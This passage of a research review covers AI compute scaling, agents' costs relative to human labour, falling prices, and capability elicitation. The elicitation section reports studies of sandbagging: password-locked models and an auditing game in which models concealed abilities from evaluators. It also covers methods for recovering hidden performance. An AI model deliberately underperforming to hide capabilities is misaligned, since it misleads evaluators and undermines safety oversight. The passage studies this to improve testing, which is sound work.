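Ord's figures have also changed in discussion. In the comments under *How well does RL scale*, an October 2025 web version of his essay, one reader objected that if RL wasted a constant share of its compute, its curve would shift without becoming flatter. The reader guessed that matching 100 times the pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. Ord agreed that the waste he had described couldn't explain the whole difference, and suggested that longer attempts explain part of it. If attempts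 lengthen steadily during training, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Elsewhere in the thread, he put the requirement at about 100,000 times more total training compute.

### Where the exchange stops

An exchange rate assumes that both kinds of compute can produce the same result, which is often untrue. Epoch AI notes that RL has made models capable of tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of inference let them do before. Ruiloba Portilla's data show a weaker form of this limit, with scores flattening as tokens increased and models with more training compute scoring higher at every token budget.

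Some tasks gain nothing from more inference. Reasoning longer does not give a model a fact it lacks, and AISI's medical-conversation scores were already flat well below the usual token budget. Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb exclude tasks that need specific knowledge or narrow skills such as rhyming.

Training can't replace inference without limit either. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the avoidable part of a well-trained model's loss is split about equally between a term for model size and a term for data. Making the model seven times smaller about doubles the size term, which then equals the larger model's two terms combined, so no amount of extra text will let the smaller model catch up. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the trade-off is often usable over a few orders of magnitude.

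Between these limits, the rate still depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. From the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. Each comparison rests on only two effort settings per model, so the ratios are imprecise.

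### Dividing a budget

If performance can be held constant while compute moves between training and inference, one split uses the least total compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference for all its users. If each extra order of magnitude of training compute can replace one order of magnitude of inference compute, the developer can train with ten times as much, run inference with a tenth as much, and get the same performance from $10 + 10 = 20$ units instead of 101.

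More generally, suppose that $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training replace $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference. At the cheapest split, a small shift in either direction leaves the total unchanged. The added training cost, proportional to $\beta T$, must then equal the saved inference cost, proportional to $\alpha I$, so

$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $T$ is training compute and $I$ is inference compute over the model's lifetime. At Jones's rate ($\beta = 1$, $\alpha \approx 1.18$), training gets 54% of the compute. At Ord's rate ($\alpha = 1.5$), it gets 60%. The choice between 225 and 1,000 changes the RL estimate 20-fold but barely affects how a developer should divide its money.

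In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord tentatively proposes splitting compute 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference. His principle is that each should get compute in proportion to how much doubling it improves capabilities. If returns are logarithmic, the gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to the gain per doubling divided by the amount already used. Under Ord's split, that gain is the same for all three, so moving a unit from one to another no longer helps.

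The numbers match his chain. If equal gains take 2 orders of magnitude of pretraining, 6 of RL and 3 of inference, the gains per order of magnitude are in the ratio

$$\frac{1}{2} : \frac{1}{6} : \frac{1}{3} = 3 : 1 : 2$$

or 50%, 17% and 33% of the budget. With Jones's rate in the first link, the shares become 44%, 19% and 37%. Ord expects pretraining's share to fall as developers run out of high-quality text. RL could also deserve more than its share because, as a commenter on his essay argued, some skills can be learned only in RL. Inference is harder to fit into a fixed split, since its cost grows with the number of users.

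Experiments on small models suggest that the best split of compute between pretraining and RL depends on how people will use the model. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, RL's best share rose with the budget when the model had one attempt at each puzzle. When it had 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, RL hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which pretraining gets the largest share at every budget, while RL's share rises and then falls as the budget grows.

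Planning to sample a model repeatedly also changes how best to pretrain it. With a budget of 140 billion FLOP per token, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a joint formula for model size, training tokens and number of attempts to 106 model checkpoints. Under this formula, the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Models they then trained this way beat Chinchilla-style ones at the same inference budgets. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the result is useful to developers who have a good way to check answers.

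### Turning inference into training

A developer can also use large amounts of inference compute to improve a model permanently. In distillation, a model solves problems with long reasoning or search, and training then teaches a model to produce the results directly. The trained model may be a smaller one, which can replace the original and takes less compute to run, or the same one, which becomes stronger and can produce better training material for the next round. For this reason, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, treats inference used inside training separately from inference at deployment.

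Suppose a model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a certain kind of problem. The developer generates 100,000 solutions, a billion tokens in all, and trains the model on versions shortened to 1,000 tokens each. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so generation and training together take as much compute as 1.3 billion tokens of inference. If the model can then solve these problems in 1,000 tokens, it saves 9,000 tokens per answer, and after about 144,000 answers it has saved as much compute as the developer used.

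AlphaZero is a well-documented case, and Jones studied it quantitatively in the board game Hex. The network starts by playing randomly. A 64-position search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network trains on games played with the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. On the 9×9 board, this loop reached nearly perfect play in just under three hours on a single graphics card, without any human games.

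However, the network replaced only part of the search. The nearly perfect player still used a 64-position search in its evaluation games. Villalobos and Atkinson found that with larger networks alone, play stalled at about 500 Elo below perfect, where a player would win only about 5% of games against a perfect opponent, and that further progress required more search.

Hex also provides a free and perfect check on results, because every game has a winner. A language model's long answers need some other check, or training on them will copy their mistakes. Distillation still works for language. For example, the small model that Yue's team tested improved after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size probably can't have strong general abilities as agents, however they are trained. The public data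 that Ruiloba Portilla examined doesn't show whether large developers repeatedly train models on their own best reasoning, as AlphaZero did.

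## Are recent gains bought by spending more on each task?

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose an improvement takes \$100 million of extra training, and customers then bring the model a billion tasks. The improvement costs ten cents per task, or five if demand doubles. Ord points out that inference costs don't spread out this way. An improvement that needs \$5 of extra inference on each task costs \$5 per task at any level of demand. If most recent gains depend on extra inference, models could keep setting records on tasks that few people could afford to give them. Ord also expects developers to rely more on inference, since by his 10,000-fold estimate further gains from RL are very expensive.

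Compute per task has grown. By Ord's figures, models became about 4,000 times larger in the seven years after GPT-2 and used about 100,000 times more tokens on each task. Together, these increases amount to 400 million times the computation. Over the same period, the longest tasks the best model could do went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, a factor of a few thousand. To keep the models' cost per hour of human work level, better chips and algorithms would have had to cut the cost of computation roughly 100,000-fold. The reduction needed is actually smaller, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

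### Ord's hourly rates

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) calculates an AI agent's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a person. If an agent with a two-hour horizon spends \$20 on a two-hour task, its rate is \$10 an hour, however long the agent itself runs.

METR told Ord that he could not use its total spending to answer his question, because it runs each model until performance stops improving and sometimes uses many times more tokens than that takes. Ord therefore worked from METR's chart of time horizon against cost for GPT-5 and several other models. For each model he looked for the "sweet spot", the task length at which the hourly rate is lowest. Beyond it, each extra minute of horizon costs more than the average minute before it. The lowest hourly rate for the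 human engineers in the chart was \$120.

| Model | Hourly rate at a cheap point | Share of human cost | Hourly rate near the model's limit | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | \$0.40 (sweet spot) | 0.3% | \$13 (start of plateau) | 11% |
| GPT-5 | \$13 (45-minute tasks) | 11% | \$120 (2-hour tasks) | 100% |
| o3 | \$40 (sweet spot) | 33% | \$350 (1.5-hour tasks) | 290% |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about \$10 to run on a 45-minute task and \$240 on a two-hour task, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. The agent also fails half of the tasks at its horizon, and the customer pays for those attempts too.

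Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and near their plateaus. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference partly drives METR's trend. If so, practical use will lag further behind the horizons METR reports.

The evidence is weak, and Ord lists most of the reasons himself. The chart covers only a few models. Some of the curves turn up at the end because the model gave its answer only at the last moment, which makes the plateau hard to locate. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, so the costs on their curves may be several times too high. Correcting a threefold overestimate would bring o3's \$350 just below the human wage. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models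 and the others.

Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, though his question is about how the two are related. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, and Grok 4, from July 2025, both have the lowest hourly cost in his data, 40 cents.

### Bigger tasks or more effort

A rising bill per task can mean two different things, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The agent may be doing work that would also have cost more from a person, or it may be spending more compared with what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose an old model can do one-hour tasks, and two new models can both do eight-hour tasks:

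| Model | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost at \$120 an hour | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | \$6 | \$120 | 5% |
| New model A | 8 hours | \$48 | \$960 | 5% |
| New model B | 8 hours | \$480 | \$960 | 50% |

Model A costs eight times as much per task as the old model because the task is eight times as large. Developers could repeat that gain many times without making the agent less competitive. Model B costs 80 times as much per task, with a factor of eight from the larger task and a factor of ten from greater effort. Another tenfold rise in effort would make it five times as expensive as a person. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains like Model B's.

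He expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to human cost on short tasks and faster on longer ones, so that each extension of the horizon takes more and more compute. The main effect of a more capable model is that this faster rise starts at longer tasks. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

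Ord's GPT-5 figures fall beyond the bend. Greenblatt mentions that eight times the compute might double the horizon where answers are easy to check, and GPT-5's costs rise at about that rate for tasks between 45 minutes and two hours long. At that rate, the cost per human hour quadruples each time task length doubles. Greenblatt could accept all the numbers in Ord's table and still deny that progress depends on this kind of spending, provided that the next model can do two-hour tasks before reaching its own bend.

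Anders Woodruff estimated in 2026 that frontier models work at about 3% of human cost at their 50% horizon, with no upward trend. At a human wage of \$120 an hour, that is \$3.60 per hour of human work, compared with \$120 for GPT-5 in Ord's table. At a 3% share, spending relative to wages could rise about 33-fold before an agent costs as much as a person. AISI's cybersecurity tests are compatible with a low figure, since even the most expensive run at the 50-million-token limit cost less than \$60, or about 6% of a day's wages at Ord's rate. Woodruff's result is the most direct answer so far to Ord's question, and it supports Greenblatt's view.

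### What the ratio counts

A ratio of 3% is meaningful only if the ratio is defined. In a July 2026 review of such measures, METR (2026) points out that the ratio of human to agent cost is the same at every score when one cost curve is a constant multiple of the other. Agents' curves usually flatten sooner than people's, so the ratio depends on the chosen score. In Ord's data, Grok 4 costs 0.3% or 11% of the human wage, depending on the point chosen.

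Failed runs also add to the cost. METR's review describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At a 50% horizon this doubles the cost, so 3% of the human cost per attempt becomes 6% per success. But retries don't help with tasks that a model never solves. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never the rest, and a customer tries it on every task before paying a person to do the failures, the total is 3% + 50% = 53% of the human cost. At 10% per attempt, it would be 60%. With ratios this low, reliability and the time someone spends checking the work affect the total far more than the price of inference.

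The choice of tasks can also distort the ratio. Greenblatt's definition uses the cost of tasks at exactly the stated length, because an average over a whole test depends on its mix of short and long tasks. If a test has ninety 15-minute tasks that cost \$1 each and ten 8-hour tasks that cost \$100 each, the average cost is \$10.90 per task. Dividing that by eight hours gives \$1.36 an hour, but the 8-hour tasks cost \$12.50 an hour.

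Some scores also take several runs. *Beyond Final Scores*, a 2026 evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, reports a best-of-three score of 0.790 for Claude Opus 4.7 at a mean cost of \$89.90 per task, and 0.772 for GPT-5.5 at \$16.50. These costs are averages over the three runs, so the best-of-three scores cost about \$270 and \$50 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.018 higher but cost more than five times as much, so the top scorer's price can greatly overstate the cost of nearly the same performance.

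Tokens are sometimes a small part of the cost of running an agent. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly \$2,500. It then gave agents the March 2026 record, a training run of about 86 seconds, to try to shorten. Experiments, which used four machines with Nvidia H100 chips, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so a ratio based on tokens alone would have left out most of the cost.

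METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and an agent make equal progress. Above it, people make more progress for the same money. After more than \$10,000 of spending, METR put the horizons at between \$0 and \$3,000, and the best agent was competitive with people up to an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but repeated timing showed that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR suspects that its scaffold wasted experiments, but doubts that a better one would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress slows as spending rises. The cost of human work is very uncertain.

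This result is compatible with a 3% ratio on tasks with a definite end. The speedrun has no set endpoint, and its record already includes the easy improvements, so it shows how agents perform once returns have begun to diminish. Ord's concern about rising costs is therefore more plausible for open-ended research than for ordinary software tasks.

### The price of the same result a year later

A new ability that is too expensive when it first appears may become cheaper. Epoch AI objects that all the models in Ord's chart were among the best at release, so the chart leaves out later price cuts. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or a little over fivefold a year if that rate held.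 Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, work that costs \$50,000 today would cost \$500 in two years.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this with more models. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for April 2024 to November 2025, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

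| Benchmark | Annual fall in the cost of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The SWE-bench interval extends below 1, so the data don't rule out a price rise on that benchmark. The falls are smaller when the models that others had beaten are included. Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach's team attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

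Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A benchmark's questions stay the same from year to year, so longer tasks can't explain this rise. It is mostly extra effort of the kind that worries Ord, although the cost started very low. Among models that had ever offered the best score at their price, the median cost of a full run of GPQA Diamond was eight cents.

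Gundlach's team also estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending, and the answer depended heavily on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed cut the yearly rate of improvement by nearly half among the models that offered the best value. On the other two benchmarks, it cut the rate by less than a fifth. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but the regression can't separate the effect of cost from that of release date, because there are so few models and newer ones cost more.

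In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in a different quantity, the price of a token from a model of given ability. Zhu estimated this price for each month from 21,024 listed prices. It fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), and didn't fall at all in the last seven months. The index covers the whole market rather than the cheapest way to reach a given score, and it measures the price of tokens rather than of finished work. The second difference can matter a lot, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, where the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the result fell by two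 thirds.

An index of the price per completed task would bear directly on Ord's question. Zhu's first version, in August 2026, included one, but Zhu withdrew the result in a revision dated November. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, had counted the tokens that each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. Two of the index's three versions gave a central estimate of a rise and the third a fall, and every interval included zero. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models used in Epoch AI's estimate, so Zhu concludes that it can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

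### Where the two sides agree

Epoch AI and Ord disagree less than their titles suggest. Epoch AI accepts that much of the gain from RL comes from longer outputs, and that inference can be expensive when a model first manages new, harder tasks. Ord accepts that users could wait for prices to fall. At Epoch AI's rates, an ability that arrives at 290% of human cost, as with o3, would take one to one and a half years to fall to 29%. They still disagree about whether each new ability arrives at a higher multiple of human cost than the last, which would make each wait longer.

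One reader of Greenblatt's essay proposed comparing how quickly inference costs and time horizons double. If costs double faster, Ord is right about the trend. If the two keep pace, the agents are doing larger tasks at a constant share of human cost. The comparison needs a full curve of success against spending for each model, using prices at the model's release. The curves must cover tasks of known human length and include failed runs. Each model's cost must also come from the same point on its curve, such as the start of the plateau. Otherwise, a change in the evaluator's token limit would look like a change in the models.

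Measuring the wait requires a second set of data, collected by rerunning the same tasks at regular intervals with whichever model is cheapest at the time. Zhu asks for monthly token counts for this reason. For research tasks like the speedrun, the records would also need to include the compute used for experiments.

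## How can one tell what a model could do with better elicitation?

Comparing an agent's cost with a person's assumes that the evaluator has found a good way to use the agent. A poor prompt or scaffold makes a model look weaker and more expensive than it is. A customer misled in this way only wastes money. But when a test is meant to show whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, a misleadingly low score may lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards.

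### Who elicits, and with what

Elicitable capability is the best performance that a stated person or group could get from a finished model with a stated budget, level of skill and kind of access. Changing any of these can greatly change the result. A larger token budget made the best models' time horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks about seven times longer. Skill also matters. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. So does access to a model's parameters, which let DeepSeek use RL on its base model to reach twice the AIME score that people could get by prompting DeepSeek-V3.

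*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses a narrower definition. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well with the prompt it is given, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition covers what someone could do through a company's ordinary interface but not what fine-tuning would add, so it is too narrow for a model whose parameters are public or stolen.

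### Why a low score proves little

A test result is a lower bound on what a model could do with better elicitation, provided that the scoring is sound and the model hadn't seen the answers in training. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but failing shows only that the prompt, scaffold and budget used in the test didn't work.

Repeating the test helps only a little. If an evaluator runs 300 attempts at a task and all of them fail, they still can't confidently rule out a success rate of 1%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts and could recognise a success would have a 63% chance of getting one. More failed attempts would lower the highest plausible success rate, but only for the method the evaluator tried. Elicitation can keep raising the lower bound on what a model can do, but it can't prove an upper bound, because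 someone may later find a better prompt or invent a new technique. Anyone testing GPT-3 in 2020, for example, had no published results on chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei's team described two years later.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't check how much capability they failed to elicit, because they don't know the model's full ability. Greenblatt's team got around this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers can measure how much of that score an elicitation method recovers without it.

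The tests covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Fine-tuning on correct solutions recovered most of the hidden ability with few examples. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. The right choice among four options carries at most two bits, so even 512 answers carry about a thousand bits, which is too little to teach the subjects from nothing, and the model must have had the knowledge already.

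Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But recovery fell short in several cases:

- With solutions written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their true level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt's team thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
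- On finding faults in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.
- With no demonstrations, only right-or-wrong scores, RL recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's visible performance was very poor and gave RL few successes to reinforce.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic in which evaluators did not know which models were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. With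 another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task nevertheless restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while prompting was unreliable. The evaluators still misjudged models because honest ones sometimes improved with training too. That is a serious problem for catching deceptive models, but it matters much less for estimating capability, since anyone who can do the same training can get the higher score.

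Taylor's team found that demonstrations worked only if they came from a task on which the model was holding back. Greenblatt's team had similarly found that training on subjects outside the locked set did little. Evaluators can't use the method that worked best if they don't know what is hidden, or if no person can do the task and provide a correct answer.

Fine-tuning looks less dependable in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which compared methods for recovering suppressed ability in versions of Mistral, an open model. Some versions were password-locked, and others had their ability suppressed by circuit breaking. The table gives accuracy in percent after each method was applied. The last row is the paper's new method, which alters the components that relate each token to earlier ones.

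| Elicitation method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning (better of two versions) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Altering attention components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did badly on the locked models, where simple prompts were enough, but well on a circuit-broken model, where prompting with five examples failed. Its results also varied widely between repeated trials. An evaluator using only one standard method would have badly underestimated at least one of the four models. The new method avoided this, though it scored a few points below the best method on two of them.

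*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports another alternative, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. The method matched fine-tuning across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models another team had released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden gap in two versions of Mistral, but only 44% in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

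All these recovery rates may be too optimistic for real cases. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a test model's hidden ability is easy to recover, success shows the weakness of the model more than the strength of the method. Its own test models made recovery harder, both by prompting and by training. Greenblatt's team had warned that an ability hidden by a password may be unusually easy to recover. When they trained very small models with the lock from the beginning instead of adding it later, recovery took two to four times as many examples. Locked models also show only whether a method can recover what a prompt could have elicited, so they give no estimate of what a new tool or a long RL run would add.

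### Safety margins

Nobody can directly measure the capability that a test fails to elicit, so evaluators put more effort into elicitation and then leave room for error. METR published guidelines on approximating an agent's full potential, with checks on whether a test is valid, and a short report outlining research that could determine how large a "safety margin" to leave for later enhancements. METR described the collection, version 0.1, as an early working draft.

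Developers first stated their safety buffers in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. Tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency gives nine times the effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous level of capability, and for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months.

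Davidson's team estimates that a single enhancement could use up that buffer immediately, though their estimates are probably too high. The 1% rule would have covered most of the fine-tuning in their survey, but not the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero.

Some developers also measure the interval between tests in months. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic changed its schedule that year to every fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. A schedule in months covers techniques that use hardly any compute, but it assumes those techniques arrive at a steady rate, which Eli and Joel couldn't establish from the data.

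Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic had also fallen short of these rules in practice. On the policy's updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

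The current frameworks of all three companies rely more on judgement:

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets no numerical margin for better elicitation. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models, explaining its reasoning and presenting its evidence about capabilities. The policy's thresholds specify who is eliciting the capabilities. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

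OpenAI (2026) still called version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August, the company was applying the framework's cybersecurity threshold to Astra, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities with tests that are practical to run often, and checks these with occasional deeper studies. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find a method that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper bound.

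Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps a "safety buffer" but doesn't specify its size. Alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Testers try to include the scaffolds and inference compute of systems that people will probably build with the model. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, so its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

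These schedules deal differently with enhancements that arrive after release. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version if its capabilities have grown materially, but a scaffold that outsiders build creates no new version, so the company has to notice it through monitoring. Anthropic's regular reports cover all deployed models, even those that have not changed, so they could reveal a gain from a new scaffold if Anthropic repeats the tests with it.

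### When testing costs most

Thorough elicitation costs the most when a capability is new. In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) estimated that thorough and timely testing of reasoning models would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, while the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Evaluators who decline to pay at the start may therefore learn about a capability only once many people can afford it.

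Suppose a new model can do a dangerous kind of task, but only with \$1,000 of inference per attempt. Testing it on 100 tasks with five attempts at each costs \$500,000. If prices fall tenfold in a year, the same test then costs \$50,000, and anyone with \$100 can make an attempt. Waiting a year to test would save \$450,000 but give up a year of warning. Most of the later estimates by Epoch AI and Gundlach's team are near the low end of Cottier's range, so the low end is a safer basis for planning than the high end. The lost warning would still matter at that rate, because a tenfold fall in a year is fast compared with the time it takes to pass a law or repair vulnerable software.

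Thorough testing takes staff time as well as money. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it moved to every six months. The blue team in the sandbagging experiment spent 240 person-hours on five models, with clear right answers to test against. A laboratory that releases a new model every few weeks would need a permanent staff for such work.

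### Gains that no user could get

Evaluators can also overestimate a model by counting performance that nobody could obtain outside the test. Training on correct demonstrations may teach the model a task instead of revealing an ability it already had, particularly if there are hundreds of demonstrations and the training is long. To check for this, evaluators can train a model known to lack the ability on the same demonstrations. If it improves as much, the demonstrations probably supplied the skill. Feedback can inflate results in a similar way, as in the AISI runs on Humanity's Last Exam in which models were told whether each answer was right.

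A developer that overestimates a model's capabilities may restrict a useful model for no benefit, or delay a release while it builds safeguards against something its users can't do. If testing regularly leads to warnings about dangers that never appear, people will also take the next warning less seriously. To guard against overestimates, since 2024 Anthropic has tried to match its testing effort to what potential adversaries would realistically do, and Google DeepMind has considered the systems that are likely to exist.

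Some obstacles to eliciting a capability disappear faster than others, so what counts as realistic changes over time. Inference prices fall quickly, so an expensive test can be a good forecast of ordinary use. Cheaper computing doesn't give users a result that depends on the benchmark's own answer key. Skill is an intermediate case, because one expert can build a scaffold and publish it for everyone. Evaluators could therefore report several figures for the same model, such as one for an ordinary subscriber and one for a well-funded team that has the model's parameters, and state the budget, access and help behind each.

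## Do forecasts based on pretraining compute miss capability?

Forecasters have to allow for better scaffolds before they exist, while evaluators can rerun a test once someone builds one. Many well-known forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, because developers have increased it steadily enough to extrapolate. Most of these forecasts represent everything that happens after pretraining with a single smooth term or leave it out.

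### From compute to a date

A compute-based forecast needs three estimates: how much compute it would take to train a system with some target ability using today's methods, how fast developers will add compute, and how fast better algorithms will lower the requirement. Suppose the target needs $R$ times as much compute as today's largest run, compute grows by a factor of $g_c$ a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $g_a$. The target is then

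$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g_c\, g_a)}$$

years away. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a target a million times beyond today's largest run is 5.6 years off. Post-training gains have no place of their own in this formula. A forecaster can fold them into $g_a$, use them to lower $R$, or ignore them.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI). The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Her highest was the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. She weighted these and several anchors in between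 and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Her estimate covered later gains only through algorithmic progress, which she assumed would halve the requirement every two to three years or so.

That rate now looks much too slow even for pretraining alone. Over a decade, it would lower the requirement 10- to 32-fold, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate of a threefold yearly gain would lower it almost 60,000-fold. If Cotra's original date turns out to be too late, post-training may be a small part of the reason. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding threshold, systems that could automate AI research.

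Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of enhancements, also published a model of AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy that year. It also starts from a compute requirement, with a best guess of about $10^{36}$ FLOP using 2022 algorithms, but its algorithmic term isn't fixed. As AI systems take over research tasks, they speed up progress in software and hardware, which produces better AI systems. The model also lets extra run-time compute replace training compute, up to a limit. Better prompts, tools and RL methods would count as software progress, so a sudden improvement in one would show up only as part of an average.

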